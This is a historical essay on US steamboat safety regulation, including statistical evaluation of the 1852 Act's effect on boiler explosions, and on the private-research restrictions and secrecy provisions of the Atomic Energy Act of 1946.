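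Enforcement also varied from place to place. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors in its own district had not been strict enough with owners. Standards for licensing pilots differed so much that in 1853 the Board made each pilot get the approval of every local board along his route. In November 1855 a Treasury special agent reported that the nine supervising inspectors used wide discretion and that the Act did not operate uniformly. He wrote that "a body without a head is a monster" and that a body with nine heads was one too. The Board rejected similar complaints in 1860, but it relied on its own investigation.

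A larger gap was that the Act did not cover ferries, freight boats or tugs. They remained under the 1838 law, and their pilots did not have to follow the Board's rules for passing other vessels. The Board suspected that this was causing collisions with passenger steamers, and as early as 1853 it asked Congress to include these boats. In 1856 it spent almost all of a special meeting in Washington lobbying for a 28-section bill. The House seems to have passed some of the Board's proposals in 1860, but the Senate did not take them up. In 1864 Congress extended the Act to ferries, tugs and canal boats that carried paying passengers. Some owners of exempt boats had already asked for inspection.

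The worst disaster of the period happened on a boat that the Act did cover, the *Sultana*, which exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on April 27, 1865. It could legally carry 376 passengers, but Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, puts the number aboard at more than 2,400. Most were Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. *Steamboat Act of 1852* estimates that just over 1,500 people died, while Voulgaris cites an estimate of 1,800.

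A legal limit on passengers offered little protection if a captain ignored it. The Act made the master and owners forfeit the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, but only if somebody sued them afterwards. The *Sultana* also had a damaged boiler. The man who repaired it at Vicksburg told the inquiry that it needed more work but that the captain was in a hurry to leave. Vicksburg was not one of the 25 districts that the 1852 Act gave a local board.

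The pilot testified that the *Sultana* was "fully supplied" with 76 life preservers. Even carrying only its legal number of passengers, the boat would have needed 300 more preservers or floats.

### The Act of 1871

The main reforms in the 1871 law had been proposed before the *Sultana* disaster. The Treasury's special agent had called for a single head of the inspection service in 1855, and the Board had been asking to regulate freight boats and tugs since 1853. Short traces the law to a bill that the head of a small steamboat division within the Treasury submitted in 1870 with the Board's approval. Voulgaris presents the *Sultana* as proof that steamboats needed more oversight, and the 1871 law as the response to weaknesses in the old one. The disaster may have helped bring about the new law, but Congress took almost six years to act.

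The U.S. Congress passed the new law on February 28, 1871. It replaced almost all the earlier legislation.

| | Act of 1852 | Act of 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels covered | Steamers carrying passengers | Nearly all American steamers on waters open to commerce, except government vessels and steamers built for canals |
| Licensed crew | Pilots and engineers | Also captains and chief mates |
| Head of the organisation | None; nine supervising inspectors of equal rank | A Supervising Inspector-General in Washington, under the Treasury Secretary |
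| Status of the Board's rules | Made by the Board on its own authority | Force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them |
| Life preservers or floats | One for each passenger | Also for officers and crew |

The new Act kept the test for high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required an instrument that recorded the highest steam pressure reached and every time the pressure exceeded the limit. Inspectors had to secure the instrument so that the crew could not touch it. Before then, inspectors generally had to rely on the crew's word for what happened between visits.

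Sources disagree about when the Steamboat Inspection Service began because its central office came later than its inspectors. Short traces the first inspections to 1838 but dates the organisation he knew to 1852, when Congress created the salaried inspectors and the Board. Voulgaris dates its firm establishment to 1871, when it acquired a head and an office in Washington. Both dates are reasonable, since the inspectors' work continued under each new Act while their chain of command changed.

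### The *General Slocum* and the move to the Coast Guard

Congress kept expanding the Service's duties. From 1894 its inspectors could examine boiler plates at the mills, which was a better safeguard than a manufacturer's stamp. Larger vessels driven by petrol or electric motors came under inspection in 1897, and large sailing ships in 1898, nearly forty years after the Board first recommended inspecting them. In 1903 the Service moved from the Treasury to the new Department of Commerce and Labor.

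On June 15, 1904, the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York's East River, and more than 1,000 people died, most of them women and children. The boat had passed a safety inspection about a month earlier. Investigators found that it lacked adequate, working firefighting equipment and that the captain had not held fire drills or trained the crew to fight fires. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the officers involved in the inspection.

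The 1871 Act already contained versions of three safety requirements that Voulgaris lists among those that followed: fire hoses able to withstand 100 psi, steam pipes to smother fires in the cargo areas, and a life jacket for everyone on board. Its section on fire pumps specified hose that could stand at least 100 psi, kept "in good order and ready for immediate service". The main failure was therefore in enforcement. The inspectors had certified a boat that did not meet rules more than thirty years old, and the annual inspection had not revealed that the crew was unprepared.

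In 1915 the *Eastland* rolled over at Chicago with about 2,500 people aboard, and 812 died. The disaster exposed a different weakness in inspection. Local inspectors still judged hull stability, although few were experts in ship design. The Supervising Inspector-General had asked in his 1914 report for specialists in Washington to approve hull plans before construction. The *Eastland* inquiry recommended much the same, but Congress had still not acted when Short published his history in 1922.

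In 1932 Congress merged the Service with the Bureau of Navigation. Fire killed 124 people on the liner *Morro Castle* in 1934, and 45 died when the *Mohawk* sank after a collision the following January. Congress reorganised the merged agency in 1936 as the Bureau of Marine Inspection and Navigation and authorised a board to investigate serious accidents. During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt transferred the bureau to the Coast Guard. The transfer became permanent in 1946 (Voulgaris 2025, *Sultana Fire*).

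## Did inspection make steamboats safer?

Supporters of the 1852 Act called it a success within months. In *The New Steamboat Law*, an August 1853 letter in Scientific American, an engineer who had campaigned for the Act claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, and that more than 500 people had been killed in the same months of 1852.

The Board of Supervising Inspectors published a longer comparison in 1857. It counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act, and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspaper totals were nearly twice those of local inspectors, who investigated the accidents. Even if the earlier figure is halved, deaths fell by about 60 percent while traffic grew. But a before-and-after comparison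 cannot separate the effect of the Act from an improvement already under way.

### Explosions per person-mile

Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the two in a paper marked as a first draft, which Mashaw still listed as unpublished in 2008. For his 1993 dissertation, David Denault, one of the three authors, had corrected the old newspaper-based lists of explosions against directories of lost steamboats. He had also updated other economic historians' estimates of how far the boats carried passengers and crew. Together, the corrected lists and updated estimates give explosions and deaths per person-mile (one person carried one mile) on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. According to Bernhardt, those rivers accounted for about four-fifths of the steamboat explosion deaths Denault counted.

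Multiplying each year's rate by that year's mileage and adding up the results over longer periods gives the following totals. The table omits 1830, the most dangerous year, because the mileage printed for it duplicates the 1828 figure.

| Years | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.45 | 17 | 37.9 | 88 | 196 |
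| 1831–1838 | 2.99 | 63 | 21.1 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1845 | 5.87 | 61 | 10.4 | 450 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 11.00 | 90 | 8.2 | 1,107 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 20.75 | 47 | 2.3 | 578 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by nearly four-fifths before the 1852 Act took effect. Langlois and colleagues stress this because historians had usually described the unregulated industry as out of control until Congress stepped in. People at the time could easily have thought so too. Traffic grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so explosions became more frequent even though each mile of travel became safer.

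Steamboat boiler explosions killed about 0.10 people per million person-miles in 1846–1852 and about 0.03 after 1852. American cars killed about 0.10 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s and close to 0.03 in 1987. The comparison is rough, because a car often carries more than one person and the steamboat figures cover only boiler explosions.

### Estimating the effect of the two Acts

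Langlois and colleagues allowed for the existing improvement by using regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The outcome was the natural logarithm of explosions, or of deaths, per million person-miles. The factors were the year, the average age of the fleet (a stand-in for the age of the boilers), the average number of people aboard (a stand-in for crowding), and a marker set to 1 for 1853 to 1860 and 0 for earlier years.

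The marker's coefficient in the explosions equation was −1.049. Because the outcome is a logarithm, explosions ran at e^−1.049, or about 35 percent, of the rate that the other factors implied, which is a reduction of about 65 percent. For deaths the coefficient was −1.755, which means a reduction of about 83 percent. Both estimates are imprecise. The statistics printed with them imply 95 percent ranges for the reductions of roughly 34 to 81 percent for explosions and 42 to 95 percent for deaths.

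The figure for deaths is probably too high. Explosions killed an average of 12.3 people each in both 1846–1852 and 1853–1860, so there is no sign that the Act made them less deadly. Taking logarithms gives a lot of weight to years with unusually few deaths, such as 1853, when only ten people died.

In the explosions equation, a 1 percent rise in crowding went with about 4 percent more explosions per person-mile. Fleet age had no clear effect, but it varied only between about 3.1 and 3.5 years. A similar marker for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain the result, and Langlois and colleagues left it out of the equations they printed.

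They also estimated what would have happened without the 1852 Act by fitting an equation to data from the earlier years and projecting it forward. In 1853 passengers travelled about 1,608 million miles and crews about 687 million, a total of 2,295 million person-miles.

- The observed rate was 0.00218 explosions per million person-miles, and 2,295 × 0.00218 is 5 explosions.
- The projected rate was 0.00950, and 2,295 × 0.00950 is about 22 explosions.

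The projection for 1853 may be a little high, since the average rate of the previous three years would have produced about 18 explosions. From 1853 to 1860, the projected rates imply about 131 explosions, compared with the 47 that occurred. Most of the difference comes from the early years. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to about 10 projected and 6 observed, because the projected rate kept falling while the observed rate had levelled off. Mashaw concludes from the study that the Act "merely accelerated" a fairly constant trend towards safety.

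The trend was uneven, though. Explosions per billion person-miles fell quickly in the 1830s but only from 10.4 to 8.2 between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, while deaths per person-mile rose. The projection assumes a further fall of about 13 percent a year. If the explosion rate had stayed at its 1846–1852 level, there would have been about 170 explosions from 1853 to 1860, and the Act would deserve more credit than Langlois and colleagues give it.

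Comparisons over a few years can mislead, as the period after 1838 shows. The explosion rate was 65 percent lower in 1839–1841 than in 1836–1838, a slightly bigger fall than the 59 percent between 1850–1852 and 1853–1855. In 1841 it would have been reasonable to call the first Act a success, but the rate then rose by about 40 percent in 1842–1845. After 1852, by contrast, it never returned to its old level.

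Deaths rose again at the end of the decade, from 108 in 1855–1857 to 346 in 1858–1860. When the *Col. Crossman* exploded in February 1858, reportedly killing 25 people, Scientific American's *Inspectors of Steamboats* raised the possibility that inspectors had become careless. Explosions rose only from 14 to 18 between those two periods, so most of the increase in deaths came from a few very deadly accidents, which could be bad luck.

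### Why was risk already falling?

Langlois and colleagues offer several explanations for the improvement before 1852. One is technical progress, much of it small changes by anonymous mechanics and boilermakers. Around 1850, engineers also gained glass gauges that resisted clouding and let them see the water level, wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in the ends of boilers, and the "doctor" pump came into wider use.

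Better knowledge may also have made steamboats safer. Commissioner Burke's 1848 report included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's little-read study, and the government printed 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation did.

They also point to changes in ownership. In 1840 groups of five or more people owned about 32 percent of western steamboats, and by 1860 they owned 14 percent. The share with a single owner rose from 17 to 27 percent. Someone who owns a whole boat bears the whole loss if it blows up, and so has more reason to train and supervise the crew.

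The regression does not test any of these explanations because it has no measure of pumps, gauges, research or ownership, and the coefficient for the year absorbs all their effects. Their timing is also wrong for the 1830s, when the rate fell fastest. The new equipment and Burke's report came more than a decade later, and the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 percent between 1830 and 1840. Gradual learning by engineers and boilermakers fits the dates better. Denault's dissertation, as Bernhardt summarises it, similarly holds that the first users of a technology suffer the most accidents and that later versions are often safer.

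The new equipment is a more serious problem for estimating the 1852 Act's effect. If owners were fitting better pumps and gauges by 1850, some of the fall after 1852 would have happened anyway. But the Act also hastened the change, because it required steam gauges and an adequate supply of water when a boat was stopped. Inventors took out about 30 patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860, and almost none before then.

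### How well does the estimate hold up?

Langlois and colleagues tested the estimate by moving the marker to four other starting dates, none of them tied to the Act. Markers beginning in 1848 and 1850 were not significant, while those beginning in 1854 and 1856 were, but less strongly than the original. This suggests that something changed in the early 1850s, but the test cannot distinguish the Act from another change a year or two earlier. The markers also overlap, since one that starts in 1854 covers most of the same years as the original.

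They then used a Chow test, which compares a single equation for the whole period with separate equations for the years before and after a break. If the separate equations fit much better, the relationship has probably changed. The test uses the sum of squared errors from each equation, which was 7.936 for the whole period, 4.61 for 1825–1851 and 0.50 for 1852–1860. With four coefficients in each equation and 36 years of data, the statistic is:

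F = [(7.936 − (4.61 + 0.50)) ÷ 4] ÷ [(4.61 + 0.50) ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

Langlois and colleagues report 5.31, apparently because their formula subtracts the 0.50 where it should add it. The correct value is still above 2.71, the threshold for significance at the 95 percent level, so the mistake does not change the conclusion. But the evidence is not very strong. The later equation estimates four coefficients from nine years of data, and it implies that crowding made boats much safer, which is hard to believe. The data also include 1852, before the Act was in force.

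The printed results of a second model, designed for counts of events, probably have the columns for explosions and deaths swapped. As printed, the coefficients imply 80 percent fewer explosions and 66 percent fewer deaths, whereas the main regression shows a larger effect on deaths. Only 47 explosions happened after the Act, too few to give an estimate as precise as the one printed for explosions, but 578 deaths could. With the columns switched back, the model implies 66 percent fewer explosions and 80 percent fewer deaths, almost the same as the main regression.

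The lack of a comparison group matters more than these slips. If boilers on the exempt freight boats, ferries and tugs had kept exploding at the old rate while passenger steamers improved, the case for inspection would be much stronger. Langlois and colleagues did not separate the two groups, so their evidence is one change of law followed by eight years of data. The sudden fall does favour the Act, though. Explosions dropped from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, and neither ownership nor engineers' skills are likely to have changed that much in a year.

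The counts are also uncertain. Their figures imply six explosions on the western rivers in 1860. Villanova University's *Statistics on Steamboat Disasters in 1860* (2017) reproduces a tally by the *Louisville Courier* that had already reached six by the end of June, before a boiler gave way on the *H. R. W. Hill* at Baton Rouge late in the year, killing 45 people. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an explosion. In *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, Scientific American hesitated to call the *Hill* accident an explosion because the end of the boiler had split open but the boiler had not burst into pieces.

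### Dangers other than boilers

Explosions were only a small share of steamboat accidents. The *Courier* counted 125 disasters on western waters in those six months, including 47 boats that sank after hitting snags (sunken trees) and 20 fires. The inspectors' national figures in *Scientific American* list 474 deaths in 1860. Explosions caused 125 of them, including the deaths on the *Hill*, and collisions caused 308, nearly all in the loss of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan.

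Snags (sunken trees) destroyed far more boats than boiler explosions did. Atack (1999), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History*, put losses at about 40 percent of the boats built before 1849, most of them to snags. Boiler inspection could not prevent those losses. Dealing with snags was the job of a separate federal programme of river improvements, the subject of Paskoff's *Troubled Waters*. The 1852 Act's rules on fire, life preservers and pilots addressed some dangers besides boiler explosions, but Langlois and colleagues measured only explosions, so their study cannot show whether steamboat travel as a whole became safer.

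### How much credit do the inspectors deserve?

Mashaw thinks the Act was almost certainly beneficial and gives most of the credit to the inspectors. In 1856 they examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers. Some companies whose boats were exempt refused to hire engineers without a federal licence, and the inspectors received requests to examine locomotives and steam engines on land. This is useful evidence because these companies had money at stake and no legal duty to comply. However, the evidence comes from the inspectors' own reports, in which they also tended to credit the Act whenever a crew put out a fire or passengers survived an accident.

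Bernhardt's research makes it doubtful that the hydrostatic test deserves the emphasis Langlois and colleagues give it. Citing letters from 1853, he reports that crews often ignored the pressure limits and usually ran their engines at 175 to 200 psi. Inspectors were satisfied if they could keep crews to 170. Inspectors tested standard boilers at 165 psi, so many boats must have been running above their tested pressure. The test could still have exposed the worst boilers, but the rules on water supply and the licensing of engineers may well have mattered more.

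Fear of lawsuits probably does not explain the improvement. According to Langlois and colleagues, Congress gave in to owners in 1852 and dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Explosions fell even though this change made it easier for owners to defend themselves in court.

A reviewer of Mashaw's later book in the Claremont Review of Books doubts that the inspectors achieved much. He argues that better technology usually accounts for the gains that safety agencies claim, and that owners already had good reason to keep their customers alive. He mainly cites road deaths per passenger-mile, which fell at about the same rate before and after the federal highway safety agency was created. He thinks the steamboat agency's really useful work was research that owners could not have done themselves.

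The comparison with roads is a fair test, and steamboats seem to pass it. The explosion rate fell only slowly in the 1840s, then dropped by 72 percent between 1846–1852 and 1853–1860. Owners had the same reasons to avoid explosions before 1852, but those had not been enough. Some owners pressed for engineers' licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest that these owners may have wanted to remove the temptation to hire unqualified men, which any one owner would find hard to resist while competitors were hiring them. The reviewer is also mistaken about the agency. The most important research came before the Board existed, and the Act regulated crews and lifesaving equipment as well as boilers.

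The data support a large and lasting fall in boiler explosions per person-mile after 1852, and the Act is the best available explanation for its timing. The size of the Act's effect is much less certain. Over eight years, there were about 84 fewer explosions than if the earlier decline had continued, and about 123 fewer than if it had stalled. At 12 deaths per explosion, that is between 1,000 and 1,500 lives, though pumps and gauges that owners would have bought without a law probably saved some of them.

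## What did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbid private researchers to do?

Steamboats stayed in private hands under inspection, but nuclear energy began as a government operation. When World War II ended, the Army controlled the plants, the plutonium and enriched uranium, and most of the unpublished results. Congress had to decide who would take these over in peacetime and how much anyone outside the government could do or know.

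### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department made the first proposal for controlling atomic energy, which became the May-Johnson bill. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces the draft to a committee under the Secretary of War and to earlier work by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime research. In October 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. It would have put a commission of military and civilian experts in charge of all forms of atomic energy. According to the American Physical Society (APS), people who broke the bill's secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

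General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside Bush and Conant. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a government history, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, with some misgivings. Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it. They lobbied Washington for civilian control and warned that the secrecy rules would damage science. The Nuclear Museum quotes Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who helped them, as objecting that the bill "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out". TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

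Truman withdrew his support late in 1945. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners. Groves opposed this bill too. He thought it had weak security provisions and too little military presence, and he did not want civilians to have custody of the bombs. He also expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people. The Senate passed the bill on June 1, 1946, the House passed it on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

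*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the defeat of the May-Johnson bill to the belief that it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed hard. The military still kept some power under the Act. A Military Liaison Committee could challenge the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on any weapons matter, and if the Secretary of War or the Navy agreed with the committee, he could take the dispute to the President. The head of the AEC's weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces.

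The scientists got much less of what they wanted on secrecy. McMahon's first draft would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". One witness told his committee that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and a measurement from 1940 supports him. American physicists had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which is basic physics, but the result also showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. After news broke in early 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, Congress dropped the distinction and restricted both kinds of information. The final law contained the same ten-year, $10,000 penalty that had alarmed the scientists in the May-Johnson bill, and it allowed the death penalty in the worst cases.

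### Who could own materials and plants

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the sole owner of all fissionable material in the United States. This meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The AEC had to compensate anyone who already owned such material or lawfully made it in private research. It could let them keep the material in their laboratories, but they could not own it.

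The AEC also owned every facility for producing fissionable material, with one exception. A private person or institution could own a facility that was useful for research if the AEC thought the facility could not make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The Act did not define the quantity or the period.

A rough calculation shows how much this left to the AEC's judgement. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. So:

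days to make a bomb's worth = 6,000 ÷ power in megawatts

A research reactor of 0.1 megawatts would need about 164 years, so it was plainly exempt. One of the wartime production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at about 250 megawatts and would need only 24 days, which put it plainly outside the exemption. But a reactor of 4 megawatts, about the power of the wartime graphite reactor at Oak Ridge, would take four years, and a prospective owner could not tell from the Act whether that was reasonable.

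The rules for raw uranium and thorium, which the Act called source materials, were looser. Private owners could hold them, but needed a licence to transfer, receive or export more than a trivial quantity once the ore had been mined.

### A physicist and a company in 1947

In 1947, a university physicist without a government contract could do theoretical work without asking anyone, and she could run a particle accelerator or study small samples of uranium. The Act exempted research from its licences for nuclear equipment and stated that its ban on private weapons did not prohibit research on them. She could therefore lawfully work out on paper how a bomb might function, but she had much less freedom to tell other people what she found.

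A private researcher could make or acquire a small reactor without a licence, provided it was for research, but she needed a licence to receive uranium in bulk. She could get enriched uranium or plutonium only from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to distribute enough for "widespread independent research" but never enough for one applicant to make a bomb. The AEC could recall the material if she ignored its safety standards or used the material for a purpose not disclosed in her application. Any plutonium her reactor produced belonged to the AEC, and inspectors would visit frequently.

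Because of the exemption, she did not need approval for the research itself, but she could do little without the AEC's material. The first reactor that a university designed, built and ran itself started up at North Carolina State College in September 1953, seven years after the Act became law. The AEC supplied the enriched uranium it ran on.

The Act completely barred private researchers from, among other things, owning fissionable material or helping to produce it abroad. They could work in a facility capable of making enough for a bomb within a few months only if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned it.

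A private company had the same freedom to do research, and could prospect for and mine uranium. With the AEC's agreement it could run a government plant under contract, but it had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without approval. The contract also required it to keep employees away from secret data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had looked into their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had cleared them. A company could apply for radioactive by-products for industrial use, though medical and research users had priority.

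To sell a product that used fissionable material, the company needed a licence that the AEC could not issue straight away. Several steps had to come first:

1. The AEC decided that the use had become practical and wrote a report to the President on its likely social, political, economic and international effects.
2. The President sent the report to Congress with his own recommendations.
3. Congress then had ninety days in which to prohibit the use or change the law. Days when either house had adjourned for more than three days did not count.
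4. If Congress did nothing, the AEC could grant licences. It could not make them exclusive, and it could revoke them at any time.

A power company could not have built a full-scale reactor under the Act, even with a favourable report and ninety days of silence from Congress. Ordinary uranium fuel turns partly into plutonium as a reactor runs, and the U.S. Congress had barred the AEC from licensing any commercial activity that produced fissionable material. A full-scale power reactor would also have been too large for the research exemption. The company could only buy electricity that the government's own reactors happened to generate. Private nuclear power therefore had to wait for a new Act in 1954.

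The patent rules weakened another incentive for private work. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation for their owners. An inventor whose work was useful for either purpose had to describe it to the AEC, normally within sixty days. The AEC could declare that a patent on a civilian invention affected the public interest, which allowed every licensed company to use the invention for a reasonable royalty. The rules also helped researchers, because no patent could stop them from using an invention in nuclear research.

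The penalties depended heavily on motive:

| Offence | Usual maximum | Maximum if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
|---|---|---|
| Illegally producing, possessing or trading in fissionable material, or making a nuclear weapon | 5 years and $10,000 | 20 years and $20,000, or life imprisonment or death |
| Most other breaches, such as trading in uranium without a licence | 2 years and $5,000 | 20 years and $20,000 |
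| Disclosing secret nuclear data | 10 years and $10,000, if the offender had reason to expect such harm or help | 20 years and $20,000, or life imprisonment or death |

A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States, not just to help another country.

### Restricted Data

The Act called secret nuclear information Restricted Data. The term covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the AEC had cleared for publication.

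The definition of Restricted Data did not mention who had produced the data. Other government secrets become secret when an authorised official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which is why people call it "born secret". Quist points out the odd consequence that a person without a security clearance could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it. At first this was mostly hypothetical, because almost all nuclear research took place inside the government's own programme.

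Quist describes the Act as prohibiting anyone from passing Restricted Data to a person without authorisation. The criminal provisions of 1946 were narrower, punishing disclosure only if the speaker intended to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. The duty to keep out colleagues without clearance applied to the AEC's contractors and licensees, who had to accept it in writing. Two independent American physicists who discussed reactor design in private were not clearly committing a crime. Publishing the same discussion was much riskier, since foreign governments read American journals. The AEC could also ask a court to forbid an expected violation.

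Lawyers soon criticised this part of the Act. James R. Newman, who had been counsel to McMahon's committee, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1947 that it undoubtedly abridged the freedom of scientific communication. Two early commentators quoted by Quist compared Congress to a tribe that walls up an image of its war god and forbids even the attendants to look at the whole of it.

The Act declared that the AEC should encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. But a physicist outside the programme had to guess whether a new result was Restricted Data, and she could face ten years in prison if she guessed wrong. She could get a definite answer from the AEC, but it had strong reasons to be cautious.

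For three decades the government obtained compliance without having to defend the doctrine in court. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. The AEC had also given four companies permits to see secret data for private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, but in the 1960s it asked them to stop this research, and all four did.

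### The break with Britain

The Act hurt Britain, an ally, more than any other foreign country. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and elsewhere, and Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. Few members of Congress knew about that agreement when they voted on the Act.

The Act forbade any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards against the bomb existed. The AEC could not give fissionable material to any foreign government. The penalties for disclosing weapons data made no exception for allies. International agreements could override the Act only if they were treaties that the Senate had approved or agreements that Congress approved after the Act was passed, so a private understanding between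 Roosevelt and Churchill did not qualify.

In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. Congress relaxed the ban slightly in 1951, letting the President share some information about reactors and the production of fissionable material, but only if the National Security Council recommended it in writing and he found that it would not endanger American security. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958. The Act at most delayed the British bomb, and in the meantime the two allies paid for much of the same work twice.

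### The *Progressive* case

The born-secret doctrine did not reach a court until 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had drawn on published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. When the Department of Energy, by then responsible for nuclear secrets, saw a copy, it told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it, but the editors declined.

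The government sought an injunction in the federal district court in Wisconsin. By then the 1954 Act had replaced the original, but it had kept the Restricted Data category and the power to seek injunctions. Government lawyers argued that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs even if each piece of information in it was already public, because Morland had assembled the pieces. The magazine replied that the First Amendment protected information gathered from open sources.

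In March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might save a country with the necessary industry a good deal of time. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because those documents were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish.

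The magazine appealed. In September, days after the appeals court heard arguments, another Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

The appeal court therefore never decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they arise, or whether facts from public sources can become Restricted Data when someone combines them. Warren's order was a preliminary ruling by a trial judge and did not bind other courts. According to Quist, the case remains the only lawsuit the government has brought over Restricted Data against a private party who would not comply.

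The government kept its claim to privately produced data, but since 1998 the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has had to make any decision to classify such data as Restricted Data personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers.

### What did secrecy achieve, and what did it cost?

The best example of useful secrecy came before the Act, and the government had no part in it. In 1940 American physicists, led by the Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard, voluntarily withheld papers on fission, including the measurement of carbon. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and, without the American result to correct them, concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently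 if its scientists had seen the American result.

Silence about a subject can also reveal secret work on it. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. Oppenheimer told the Senate in 1945 that every physicist in the country had probably guessed what Los Alamos was doing.

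The Act came too late to prevent the most important leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, more than a year before the Act passed. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied that design. Rules about what outsiders could publish would not have stopped Fuchs anyway, because he already had access. The Act's FBI investigations were a better defense against spies like him. The break with Britain probably helped too, because Fuchs went home in the summer of 1946 and kept passing information to the Soviet Union from a British laboratory that was now cut off from American weapons work.

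The clearest evidence that secrecy did harm also comes from the war. Szilard testified in December 1945 that compartmentalisation, telling each scientist only what his task required, had delayed the bomb. In his account, the Americans should have realised by the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. They learned it from the British in mid-1941, because British scientists could talk to one another. He believed that without the delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. But his own dates imply a delay of only about nine months. Without it, the first bomb would have been ready in about October 1944 instead of July 1945, still four months after the Normandy landings. He was also campaigning against the Army's secrecy when he testified.

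A second example is more persuasive because it concerns a particular plant. The Navy had developed a way of enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, which exploits the slightly different behaviour of the isotopes in a hot liquid. The Manhattan Project had known of the Navy's pilot plant since 1942 but did not adopt the process until 1944. Szilard told the Senate that the Project adopted it only because at least two scientists broke the rules and passed on what they knew. An Army representative estimated that the resulting plant shortened the war by one week.

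The Act's harm to research in peacetime is harder to measure. Companies interested in nuclear power had almost no access to secret data before 1951, when the AEC began to let some of them join study groups, of which there were eighteen by the end of 1954. Nobody can say what the companies would have built with earlier access, because the Act also forbade them to own a power reactor.

Later experience suggests that secrecy did hold back other countries to some extent. Between 1955 and 1978 the government released a great deal of Restricted Data, largely to promote nuclear power at home and abroad. Quist writes that some of it helped foreign weapons programmes more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to their worries. Officials then understood the law to bar them from reclassifying declassified data. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy the power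 to restrict some of it without reclassifying it.

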